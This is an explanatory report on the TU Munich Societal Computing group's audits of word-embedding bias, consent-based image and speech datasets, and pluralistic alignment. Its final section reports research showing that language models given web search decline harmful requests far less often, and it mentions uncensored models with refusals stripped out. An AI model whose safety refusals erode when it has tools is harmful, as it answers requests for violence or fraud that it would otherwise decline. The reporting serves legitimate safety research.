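# Orestis Papakyriakopoulos and the Societal Computing group at TU Munich: auditing generative AI, its training data and its political uses

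## The research group and what it means by an audit

Orestis Papakyriakopoulos is Professor of Societal Computing at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Societal computing combines computer science with social science and ethics. His group studies how AI systems and online platforms treat different people, where their data come from, and how they affect politics. Much of this work consists of audits. An audit is a systematic test of an AI system or dataset against a stated standard, such as equal treatment or safety, usually by people who did not build it.

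Papakyriakopoulos first studied civil engineering at the National Technical University of Athens. According to his official TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Orestis Papakyriakopoulos*, he then took a master's degree in philosophy of science and technology and a doctorate in computer science at TUM. His thesis, *Political Machines* (2020), applied machine learning to the politics of systems in which people and software act together. He was a visiting scholar at the MIT Media Lab, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton and an AI research scientist at Sony, and he has co-written several papers about datasets with Sony researchers. He has held the Munich chair since 2024.

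### Aims and setting

In the TUM interview *The way to fair digital technologies*, Papakyriakopoulos gave three aims for his research. The first is to uncover and document problems such as discrimination, hate speech and bad decision-making, and the second is to show policymakers how regulation could prevent them. The third is to study how to collect data more inclusively and build models that are "fair by design", considering fairness from the earliest stages of development and working independently of the big technology companies. Audits directly serve the first aim and give policymakers findings to act on, but finding a fault in an existing system does not by itself show how to build a fair one.

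He gave the example of a discriminatory phone system that unlocked the device by recognising its owner's face. It was worse at telling apart people of Asian background, so strangers could sometimes unlock these users' phones. He attributed such failures to developers who are unaware of the risk and whose training data (the text, images, speech or human ratings from which a model learns) reproduce society's inequalities. He said the consequences are more serious when hospitals use such systems, or when employers use them to filter applications and lenders to approve credit.

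Papakyriakopoulos told TUM that most people in companies and politics want to fix mistakes, and that the problems persist because they are complicated and their effects are often unexpected. He also thought developers had begun to pay more attention to these problems, partly because their training now covers discrimination and partly because they have come to see non-discriminatory models as more accurate. He has worked in both industry and academia, but he offered no data for these impressions. His views explain why he publishes faults and talks to the people responsible, which should do some good if those people mean well and don't know about the faults. If companies knew of the faults and profited from them, an auditor would need a regulator that could force them to act.

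These discussions take place largely at the Civic Machines Lab, which Papakyriakopoulos heads at the TUM Think Tank. The lab runs workshops for researchers, companies, non-governmental organisations and policymakers. The Policy Innovation Lab, a South African group that visited Munich, described the Munich lab's core proposition as being that people should understand and govern AI as a socio-technical system. On that view, software's effects depend on the people and institutions around it as well as on its code. For example, a face recognition error has different consequences at a border than in a photo album, and a test that measures only the error rate will miss that difference.

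TUM lists only seven members of the professorship besides Papakyriakopoulos. The group's page lists its research topics as the impact of algorithms on work (for instance, the effect of generative AI on writers and designers), the training of culturally diverse and inclusive models that handle several media at once, and the use of platforms and algorithms for political purposes. TUM addresses that list to students looking for a thesis or project and to people seeking a research post, so it is better read as a statement of interests than as a record of findings. TUM's *Teaching Offer at the Professorship of Societal Computing* describes one of the group's courses, "Aligning Generative AI to Social Values", as covering bias mitigation and systems that reflect diverse values.

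Papakyriakopoulos, Asia Biega of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and Danaé Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania were general chairs of the 2025 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), held in Athens from 23 to 26 June, according to TUM's *News and Events*. FAccT is a main venue for audits of algorithms and draws lawyers and social scientists as well as computer scientists.

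### Where an outsider can test a language model

A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers cut a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from those before it. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, training adjusts the parameters to reduce −ln p. This loss is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Over enough text the model learns grammar and many facts. It also learns how its sources tend to write about women, foreigners or nurses, because these patterns help predict the next word too, and the formula does not distinguish facts from prejudices.

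The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much use as an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, often of questions paired with good answers, to change its behaviour.

Human feedback usually comes next. People compare two answers to the same request, or rate one answer on a scale. In a common version of the method, developers use these judgments to fit a second model that gives every answer a score r, chosen so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

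1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives A about an 88 per cent chance. The developers then adjust the language model towards answers with high scores, generally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Other methods skip the scoring model and train on the preferences directly. Both approaches produce an aligned model, fine-tuned to follow its developers' standards, including declining harmful requests. Some of those standards come from the raters. When raters disagree about whether an answer is offensive, someone has to decide whether to take the majority view, average the ratings or keep the disagreement, and that decision affects what the model learns. The group studies human feedback in one of its later language model experiments.

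An outsider can test the data, the feedback or the outputs, but some are much harder to access than others. Anyone who can use a chatbot can test its outputs. Outsiders can inspect the data only if the developer has released or at least documented them, and companies seldom publish the ratings used as feedback to train a commercial model. A researcher can instead collect new ratings and use them to fine-tune an open model (one whose parameters anyone can download). This shows how a given kind of feedback affects a model, but not how a particular company trained its own.

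To audit a system's outputs, the auditor sends it inputs that differ in only one respect, such as two identical job applications under a German and a Turkish name, and repeats this often enough to separate a pattern from chance. A consistent gap is evidence of unequal treatment, whatever the developer intended. It does not reveal the cause, which may be the training text, the raters or instructions that the company adds to each conversation. A finding of no gap applies only to the kinds of requests the auditor tried.

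In an audit of documents and data, the auditor examines the dataset and the papers, licences and consent forms that belong to it, without prompting a model. The auditor tries to establish the data's provenance, meaning where it came from, who made it or appears in it, and on what terms it was collected. Such an audit can show that a set of photographs contains few dark-skinned faces, or that nobody asked the people in it for permission. A missing consent form is a fault even if every model trained on the photographs behaves well. But the auditor cannot infer a model's behaviour from its training data, because later fine-tuning may suppress a bias or add one.

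Tests of a model's outputs can go out of date quickly. When TUM's interviewer asked Papakyriakopoulos about the biggest challenge in his work, he said a student had told him that day that the model in their experiments was already too old, although the group had developed it only six months before. He said researchers face "enormous pressure to be very fast" if they want to study technologies that people are already using. A finding about one version of a chatbot may not hold for the next, and peer review alone can take longer than six months. Datasets tend to stay in circulation for years, so an audit of their contents and terms should stay useful for longer.

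### An early example: bias in word embeddings

Before chatbots were in wide use, Papakyriakopoulos had tested both representations derived from data and the behaviour of a finished system. *Bias in word embeddings* (Papakyriakopoulos, Hegelich, Medina Serrano and colleagues, 2020) traced prejudice from a body of text into a program built on it. The paper appeared at the conference that Papakyriakopoulos later helped to chair.

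A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space of many dimensions. The vectors are computed from the words that appear around each word, so words used in similar surroundings get vectors that point in similar directions. The team used a standard method called GloVe to train one set of embeddings on all of German Wikipedia and another on Facebook and Twitter content connected with Germany's six main political parties. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, puts the social media collection at about 20 million posts, comments and tweets, or half a billion tokens. The Facebook material ran from 2015 to 2018 and the tweets from January to October 2018. To compare the two sets, the researchers mapped one into the space of the other with a linear transformation intended to preserve the relative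 distances between words, and hence any bias.

Their measure of bias is a subtraction. For a word w,

bias(w) = d(w, man) − d(w, woman),

where d is the cosine distance, equal to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A word at distance 0.7 from "man" and 0.5 from "woman" would score 0.2, a lean towards women, and a word equally far from both would score zero. German complicates this, because most occupations have a masculine and a feminine form, so the team represented such concepts by pairs of words. They made similar comparisons between Germans and foreigners and between homosexual and heterosexual people.

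In the trained vectors, women were closer to nursing and secretarial work, and men to policemen and commanders. Germans were near words such as charm, passion and cooperation, while foreigners were near immigration, law and crime. The embeddings linked homosexuality with negative sentiments, hairdressers and artists, and heterosexuality with positive sentiments, blue-collar jobs and science. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia showed stronger stereotypes about what groups do, while those trained on social media showed stronger prejudice about what groups are worth. *Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020), a study of methods for removing religious bias, cites the Wikipedia result as evidence that even text from a "formal and controlled environment" yields biased vectors.

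Such a score needs careful interpretation. "Foreigner" and "immigration" would appear close together in almost any text, even one sympathetic to immigrants, and the subtraction does not separate definitions from slurs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, distinguish intrinsic measures, which examine the vectors, from extrinsic ones, which check whether a system trained with them behaves in a biased way. How well intrinsic measures predict extrinsic ones is an empirical question. The most useful part of the 2020 paper is its subsequent test of a system.

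Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to predict from a word's vector whether the word was positive or negative. They then gave it first names stereotypical of nine groups: German, Turkish, Polish, Italian, Greek, French, US American, Russian and Arabic. Names are neither positive nor negative, so an unbiased classifier should score them at zero. The researchers reported that the classifier gave positive sentiment to Germans and negative sentiment to foreigners, and that the gender differences in the embeddings carried over to it unchanged. Nobody had labelled the foreign names as negative, but their vectors fell on the negative side of the boundary the classifier had learned between positive and negative words.

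This is good evidence that bias can pass from text into word vectors and then into decisions. In the abstract, the team says it proved this transfer. That is fair for the classifiers it tested, but it built them for the experiment and fed them single words. The experiment did not measure how often a commercial product made such errors, or whether anyone lost a job because of them. Today's language models recompute a word's vector based on the sentence around it, whereas GloVe gives each word one fixed vector. Regulators are still interested in the older technique. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, included word embeddings and their biased associations in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2025).

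The team also tried two ways to reduce the bias. The first corrected the embeddings by taking words that should be neutral and removing the part of each vector that lay along the axis from bad to good. If s is a unit vector along that axis, a word vector w becomes w − (w·s)s. The second left the embeddings unchanged and adjusted the classifier, rotating the boundary between its positive and negative sides until it was at right angles to the same axis. Both reduced the bias, but correcting the classifier worked much better. The paper's explanation is that the classifier "learns further associations between the vectors", which correcting individual words does not remove. For example, a foreign name stripped of its direct link to "bad" may still lie near "crime", and the classifier can use that association. A developer who corrects the vectors and tests only the vectors could therefore approve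 a system that still discriminates.

In a last experiment, the researchers used biased embeddings to detect sexist comments. Human annotators had labelled 100,000 of the Facebook comments for sexist content, and the team trained detectors on a set with equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist comments. They compared detectors that started from random vectors, the Wikipedia embeddings, the social media embeddings and embeddings trained on sexist comments. The closer the bias in the vectors was to the bias in the comments, the better the detector worked. The best-performing design they reported was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, although that test included only comments in which every word had an embedding.

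## How images and speech are collected for training and testing

Programs that find faces, follow a person's movements or describe a photograph learn from large collections of pictures of people. Dataset makers have mostly scraped these pictures, using software to copy them from websites in bulk without asking the people in them. A scraped photograph rarely comes with its subject's age, gender or ancestry, which an auditor needs to check whether a face detector works equally well for everyone. Many dataset makers have therefore had annotators, who label the data, guess these facts from the picture.

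Annotators' guesses about the people in pictures are often poor. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites a widely used set of photographs in which annotators could not assign 40.2 per cent of the people to an age group. Annotators are also less accurate with people from outside their own demographic group. Some dataset makers discard any picture on which annotators disagree. This tends to remove people who don't fit a stereotype, such as those of mixed ancestry, so a model tested on the remaining pictures may look fairer than it is.

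In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, Sony's head of AI governance, described a catch-22 in which developers who wanted to measure bias had to rely on unethically collected pictures. Papakyriakopoulos worked on this problem with Xiang and others while at Sony. Two of their papers, from 2023, predate his Munich chair. A third, from 2024, lists TUM as his affiliation, but he did the work at Sony AI, according to a note in the paper. Sony released the fourth work, an image benchmark, in 2025. All four have Sony co-authors, so they are better evidence of the ideas he brought to Munich than of the group's work there.

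### Purpose, consent and labels

Andrews and five Sony colleagues, including Papakyriakopoulos, wrote their recommendations for people who build image datasets for testing fairness. They drew on privacy law, research ethics, earlier audits and the histories of datasets that their makers had withdrawn.

They want dataset makers to write a purpose statement before collecting anything, explaining why they need the data, what it should contain, and who may use it for what. Makers who write the description afterwards can adjust it to fit whatever they collected. The researchers suggest that reviewers judge the statement in advance, as some journals do when they accept a study based on its plan.

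Andrews and colleagues also advise against reusing a dataset built for another purpose. COCO, a popular dataset for recognising objects in everyday scenes, has no information about the people in its pictures, so researchers who use it to study fairness have to add guesses about them. Andrews and colleagues cite Fabris and colleagues, who counted 28 vision datasets used in fairness research between 2014 and 2021. Only eight were designed with fairness in mind. Seven of those eight showed people, and all seven came from the web.

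The authors ask dataset makers to get explicit permission from everyone identifiable in a picture. Participants must know enough about the project, understand it and agree without pressure. Children, and adults less able to protect themselves, must agree along with a guardian, and their own refusal is final. Participants also need a simple way to withdraw, including one that does not require internet access. An opt-out alone is not enough. The makers of FFHQ, a dataset of scraped faces, offer one, but the people in it never agreed to take part and may not know they are included.

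Some dataset makers have treated a Creative Commons licence as permission to use photographs of people. Such a licence covers the photographer's copyright, but a photographer cannot waive the privacy rights of the person photographed. The paper cites laws from Illinois, Europe and China to support this, but it overstates the European law by saying that it treats images containing faces as biometric data. Under Recital 51 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), photographs count as biometric data only when they are processed by technical means that can uniquely identify someone. The paper's main point still holds, because a photograph of a recognisable person is personal data and a copyright licence gives no legal basis for processing it.

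Bystanders can still be recognised after their faces are blurred, because researchers have trained systems that identify people from the rest of the body at rates better than chance. The authors therefore recommend removing the bystander's whole body and clothing, along with any identifying text, and replacing exact coordinates with a city and country. They also want people to check the results, because automatic detectors may miss some groups more often than others.

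For diversity, their basic advice is to ask the people in the pictures about themselves. Participants should give their exact age and, if they wish, their pronouns. They should be able to choose as many identity categories as they like and answer in their own words. The authors suggest asking which regions of the world a person's ancestors came from instead of asking about race, because racial categories vary between countries and over time. Dataset makers should also record visible traits such as skin colour and hair type, as well as the lighting, weather and camera. Without a record of the lighting, for instance, an auditor cannot tell whether a detector fails on dark skin in general or only in dim rooms. The authors also want annotators' backgrounds recorded and contributors paid more than the local minimum wage.

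The advice on diversity conflicts with the advice on privacy, because each extra fact about a person makes a test more informative but also makes the person easier to identify. The authors reduce this risk by publishing data on disability and pregnancy only as totals. For other details, they rely on consent, so people can decide whether to accept the risk.

### Datasheets for recorded speech

Speech datasets have similar faults, which a list of their languages can hide. In *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023) reviewed 220 speech datasets and 178 studies related to fairness and diversity. Anna Seo Gyeong Choi of Cornell University contributed equally with Papakyriakopoulos, and all but one of the other authors were at Sony.

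They used the review to extend the datasheet, a document in which a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and how others may use it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues had proposed datasheets for all kinds of data, borrowing the idea from the electronics industry, but their general version has no questions about accents or microphones.

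The first added question is whether the dataset's name describes its contents. The name "Korean Read Speech Corpus", for example, includes both the language and the kind of speech. Another is what conclusions the data can support. People tend to speak more formally and articulate more carefully when reading aloud than in conversation, so a system that transcribes read sentences well may transcribe a phone call poorly.

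Much of the datasheet concerns "linguistic subpopulations", groups of speakers who differ in language, accent, dialect or variety, or who have a speech impairment. Accents differ in sound, while dialects also differ in grammar and meaning. Some speakers also switch between languages, sometimes within a sentence. The datasheet is meant to ensure that dataset makers can justify which of these groups they included and which they left out.

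Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues distinguish between diversity of languages, of varieties within a language, and of speakers' social and demographic backgrounds. A dataset can have one kind of diversity and lack another. It might include a hundred languages but have nearly all its hours in English, or contain thousands of hours of English but no African American Vernacular English. Only 3 per cent of the datasets in the review included non-binary speakers. Such gaps matter when employers use speech software to screen applicants, doctors use it to take notes, or prisons use it to monitor calls.

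The authors published blank templates and worked examples, and warned that the form should not replace discussion of ethics. Completing a datasheet costs less than making new recordings, and it helps developers avoid choosing the wrong dataset. However, datasheets are voluntary, and they document gaps in the data without filling them.

### Testing a claim of diversity

In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse, in papers available up to September 2022. Depending on the dataset, "diverse" referred to weather, verbs, styles of dress or ethnicity. Makers explicitly stated why they needed diverse data for only 52.9 per cent of the datasets.

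The paper proposes borrowing from measurement theory, which social scientists use for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Researchers first define the concept, then choose an indicator, a countable stand-in for it. A team that wants geographic diversity might count the countries where photographers took the pictures. The choice of indicator can change the result. Among datasets advertised as having diverse weather, one used nine weather categories and another only three.

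The next step is to test reliability, meaning whether the same procedure gives consistent results. A team can repeat a web scrape and compare the two collections, or measure how far annotators agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one label is very common, so statisticians correct for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90 per cent of pictures but chance alone would give 80 per cent, κ is only 0.5. In the review, only makers of text datasets reported such statistics. High agreement is not always desirable, however. If a dataset is meant to capture different opinions, taking the majority label erases the minority, a problem that also arises when people rate the answers of language models.

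A dataset is valid if it captures the concept as defined. One check is convergent validity, which is whether different measures of the same concept give similar results. Another is discriminant validity, which is whether things that should be unrelated are in fact unrelated. The first Visual Question Answering (VQA) dataset fails this second check. Its makers wanted diverse and interesting questions about pictures, and they collected many types, including "What is", "How many" and "Do you see a". The opening words of a question should not give away the answer, but a model can score highly on questions that begin "Do you see a" by always answering yes, without using the picture. This is probably because people tend to ask about things they can see.

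Counting question types would have made VQA look diverse, and a model's test score might have done the same. In the review, 48.5 per cent of the datasets relied on a model's performance as evidence of their quality, but a score can rise because the model has found a shortcut like this one. Zhao and colleagues write cautiously that the finding suggests "potential low discriminant validity". Such a shortcut is a serious fault in a dataset meant to test whether models understand pictures.

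Their longer case study finds both strengths and weaknesses in Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million licensed photographs in which software has outlined more than a billion objects. The dataset's makers defined their indicators clearly and compared the sizes and shapes of the objects with those in earlier datasets. To show geographic diversity, they used software to infer each picture's country from place names in its caption, a method that can confuse the US state of Georgia with the country. They also did not publish the instructions given to photographers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the variety was planned or came from the large number of pictures.

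The review ends before the recent boom in generative AI, so its percentages may not describe newer datasets, but later papers still draw on its method. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) recommends measurement theory for text data, while warning that the theory was not designed for that purpose and can be hard to transfer. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) uses the five definitions of diversity identified by Zhao and colleagues to specify which kinds it studies, which are diversity in the content of the data and in the demographics of the people in it.

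### A benchmark built with consent

Sony AI put much of this advice into practice in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it presented in *Nature* in November 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of test material for comparing systems. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, list Papakyriakopoulos among its 25 creators. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and territories according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*

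Four outside companies recruited the participants, who submitted their own photographs and described themselves. Participants signed a consent form after being warned that strangers might misuse the pictures, for instance to make deepfakes. They can withdraw and keep their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony replaces their pictures, issues a new version of the dataset and tells users to delete the old one, but it cannot undo publications or software already derived from the data. Participants and annotators received at least the minimum wage in their country of residence, a slightly lower standard than the 2023 paper had recommended.

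The provenance of FHIBE's images is unusually well documented, but not certain. Sony searched the web for copies of the submitted pictures in case someone had passed off scraped photographs as their own, but Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that such searches can miss cases. The participants also don't represent the world's population. They had to be adults and pass a short English test, and Sony excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas. Older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented, while people of African and Asian ancestry are over-represented. Nature Asia reports that the creators compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and found that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent. That was Sony's assessment of its own product, but outsiders can use the detailed datasheet to check it.

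The team used the benchmark to test systems that detect faces, locate people's limbs, or check whether two photographs show the same person. The systems tended to work better for younger people and those with lighter skin, although results varied by model and task, according to *FHIBE: A New Standard for Ethical AI Evaluation*, an account by the Sony team's leader.

The team also tested two vision-language models. CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, misgendered people based on hairstyle and presentation. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with rural settings and crime. Xiang, quoted in Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*, said that such models often linked long hair with "she" and short hair with "he". Researchers could identify these errors because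 participants had reported their own pronouns, ancestry and hairstyles. If annotators had guessed these details, they might have made the same mistakes as the models.

CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so these results do not show how current chatbots handle pictures. Comparisons between small groups are also imprecise, because Sony aimed for a roughly even spread over 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, or about 40 people in each. If a model were right about 90 per cent of the people in such a group, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The benchmark can therefore detect large gaps between these groups but may miss modest ones.

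The evidence on images in this body of work comes from FHIBE, not from an audit of image generators by the Munich group. FHIBE covers the repair and sharpening of faces in existing photographs, but it does not test what a generator draws when a user asks for "a doctor" or "a criminal", so it cannot show whether image generators repeat BLIP-2's associations.

### Cost and scale

The main objection to collecting data this way is that it costs too much at the scale needed to train generative models. The spending on FHIBE supports this objection. Sony spent about $308,500 on collecting the images and about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform, not counting its own team's work. Collection alone cost about $30 per published picture, so a billion pictures would cost about $30 billion at the same rate.

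That figure is too high for a training set, which would not need such detailed labels. Andrews and colleagues give a lower one from GeoDE, a set of 62,000 photographs of objects supplied by paid contributors. GeoDE cost $1.08 per picture and contains no personally identifiable information, which removes much of the work of managing consent. At that price, a billion pictures would still cost more than $1 billion, and the dataset's makers would have to find enough people willing to supply them.

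The authors' most convincing reply is that they wrote their recommendations for test data. A test set can be thousands of times smaller than a training set and still expose a fault, as FHIBE did, and many companies can share the cost of one. Sony lets others use the benchmark for free but forbids them to train models on it, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. This also bars anyone from using its labels to train a classifier that guesses people's race or gender.

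Andrews and colleagues accept that their approach may not scale to training sets of billions of images, and Xiang said the same of FHIBE in Sony AI's *Advancing AI Highlights from November*. They suggest that organisations pool their resources and that funders move money away from methods that need enormous amounts of data. They also question the value of scale, noting that huge scraped collections have contained racist stereotypes and images of rape. Zhao and colleagues add that more pictures do not automatically bring more diversity. These are good reasons to collect data more carefully, but they do not show that a developer could train a competitive image generator using only pictures collected with consent.

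Xiang told AIhub that the two sides might "meet in the middle", with researchers learning to train on less data while others make ethical collection cheaper. Licensed collections such as Segment Anything are a partial step because they settle the photographer's rights, but the photographer's licence does not establish that everyone in the picture agreed. In July 2026, AI Magazine (2026) was still asking why more companies had not followed Sony's example. Xiang told the magazine that the work is far more complex than scraping and requires legal, privacy and technical teams to coordinate closely.

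## Two experiments on the safety of language models

In the first of two experiments led from Munich, Papakyriakopoulos and his co-authors tested how a model changes depending on whose ratings of its answers the developer includes. In the second, they tested whether an aligned model still declines harmful requests once it can search the web.

### Raters who disagree

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers. The prompts all concerned gender and came from existing collections of hostile, biased or harmful requests. The researchers used an "uncensored" model, one without safety filtering, so that participants would see offensive answers as well as acceptable ones. To vary the answers, they also told the model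 to respond from different perspectives, such as those of a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

Each participant rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed in 85.3 per cent of cases. Such disagreement is normal, and *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, which draws on 15,000 people in five countries, reports that human preferences vary much more than the answers of 21 language models.

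Some of the disagreement was related to participants' gender, race and politics. According to Ali and colleagues, men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five dimensions.

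These percentages describe differences in odds, not points on the rating scale. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratio for men was 0.821, so a man's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were about 18 per cent lower than a woman's. If 30 per cent of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 26 per cent of men would. In their abstract, Ali and colleagues mistakenly give 27.9 per cent as the conservatives' difference on emotional awareness, but in their regression results that is the difference on sensitivity. The error remains in the version that the AAAI conference published in March 2026.

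### From ratings to a fine-tuned model

The researchers then used the ratings to fine-tune seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their main method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate scoring model. It uses pairs of answers, one that raters preferred and one that they rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. For each answer, DPO computes

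s = ln(probability under the model in training) − ln(probability under the original model),

and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

−ln[1 / (1 + e^(−(s(preferred) − s(rejected))))].

Before training, both values of s are zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

Ali and colleagues measured the results with a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers in place of human raters. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score toxicity from 0 to 1 and mark each answer as emotionally aware or not. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with its ratings 85 per cent of the time. With so few answers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

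Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences are small but were statistically significant when the team pooled the seven models. The comparison by race relies on 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness.

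The authors describe the higher scores as improvements, which is questionable in a study of plural values because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of emotional awareness to every model. A model trained on Black participants' ratings may have learned a style that those participants value but GPT-4o-mini does not score highly. The team could have tested this by showing the fine-tuned models' answers to people from each group.

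### What to do with disagreement

The study's best-known result is about the effect of removing disagreement from the toxicity ratings before training. Ali and colleagues prepared the ratings in five ways, fine-tuned models on each version, and measured how much toxicity fell from its level before fine-tuning.

| Treatment of the ratings | Approximate amount of data left | Reduction in toxicity |
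|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 ratings | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 labels | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 1,761 labels | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's judgment | 1,761 labels | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 260 labels | 0.039 |

The claim that preserving disagreement works 53 per cent better than majority voting comes from dividing 0.242 by 0.158. But the treatments left very different amounts of data. Requiring unanimity removed about 85 per cent of the answers, and the authors acknowledge that it "results in fewer examples". They gave each demographic group an equal number of ratings in the earlier comparison, but they describe no such control here. The poor result for unanimity may therefore have little to do with lost opinions.

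Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because both leave one label per answer. Averaging still did much better, so the amount of data cannot fully explain the gap. Averaging also erases disagreement, yet it performed about as well as keeping every rating. A more likely reason for the gap is that majority voting discards information. When three people choose among five options, they often choose three different ones, and the researchers broke such ties at random. That would explain why majority voting did barely better than keeping a single rater's judgment. The experiment is good evidence for using every rating, but weaker evidence that a model benefits from training on the disagreement.

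Finer rating scales also helped. The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a binary version by 0.198, so the five-point scale's reduction was 22 per cent larger than the binary version's. The team made the shorter versions by converting the five-point ratings rather than collecting new ones. It dropped the neutral ratings from the binary version, which again left less data.

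The researchers also compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, a model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer receives a reward, and training favours the answers that beat the group's average. When the team trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. This does not show that DPO is better in general. GRPO needs a reward for every new answer, but participants had rated only the original ones, and the authors do not explain how they scored the rest. DPO reduced toxicity more, by 0.243, when the team trained for low toxicity alone, so there was a trade-off between the two goals.

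Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive approaches "enhance safety outcomes", but their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the choice of raters and the handling of their ratings both affect a model's behaviour. They did not compare a diverse group of raters with a uniform group of the same size. All seven models were uncensored versions, so the results may not apply to commercial models that have already had safety training.

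Keeping every rating still produces one model for everybody. Ali, Kocak and colleagues warned in an earlier workshop paper on the same ratings, *Data Curation for Pluralistic Alignment*, that existing training methods cannot handle such diverse values. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the problem without fine-tuning, by generating separate answers that reflect different values and then combining them or choosing among them.

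### Giving a model a search tool

An aligned model can also become less safe without further training. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied retrieval agents, which are language models that can decide to search Wikipedia or the web and use what they find in their answers. Many chatbots now work this way, including when people ask them about elections.

The team tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Each model answered without search, as an agent that searched Wikipedia, and as two web search agents built with different software. For comparison, the researchers used uncensored versions of the four open models, which other developers had modified to remove refusals.

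Search made answers more accurate. On a five-point scale, Llama's score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions about Wikipedia content, and from 3.30 to 3.59 or 3.68, depending on the agent, on questions about web content. The researchers then gave every model two sets of questions about social groups and two sets of harmful requests. Prometheus-7B, a model trained to evaluate other models, judged the answers. Its agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was between 0.75 and 0.86 on samples of 50 answers.

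The main measure was the refusal rate, the share of unsafe test requests that a model declines to answer. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for 200 unsafe requests on subjects such as violence and fraud. It includes only one of the two web agents.

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety prompt | Uncensored, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96 | 68 | 55 | 77 | 6 |
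| Llama | 98 | 86 | 88 | 87 | 79 |
| Gemma | 98 | 79 | 78 | 93 | 75 |
| Mistral | 95 | 81 | 79 | 78 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 85 | 89 | 94 | not tested |

Agents without a safety prompt refused less often than the same models without search in all 60 comparisons across the five models, four tests and three kinds of agent. This is strong evidence that adding search weakened refusals in these models. The authors also say that safety declines further as access widens from Wikipedia to the web, but this pattern is much less consistent, since the web agents refused less often than the Wikipedia agent in only 25 of 40 comparisons. The most dramatic result on this test was Qwen's fall to 55 per cent in one web agent, but it refused 82 per cent of requests in the other, which used the same search engine, so the software around a model evidently matters too.

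When a model answers a request it used to refuse, the answer is not always harmful. Prometheus also scored the safety of the answers from 1 to 5, and Qwen's average on the same test fell from 4.91 to 4.14. Prometheus's instructions describe an answer that scores 4 as appropriate and free of harmful content, although an average above 4 can still include a minority of dangerous answers. On the second harm test, which has tasks such as spreading misinformation, Qwen's score fell further, from 4.82 to 3.75.

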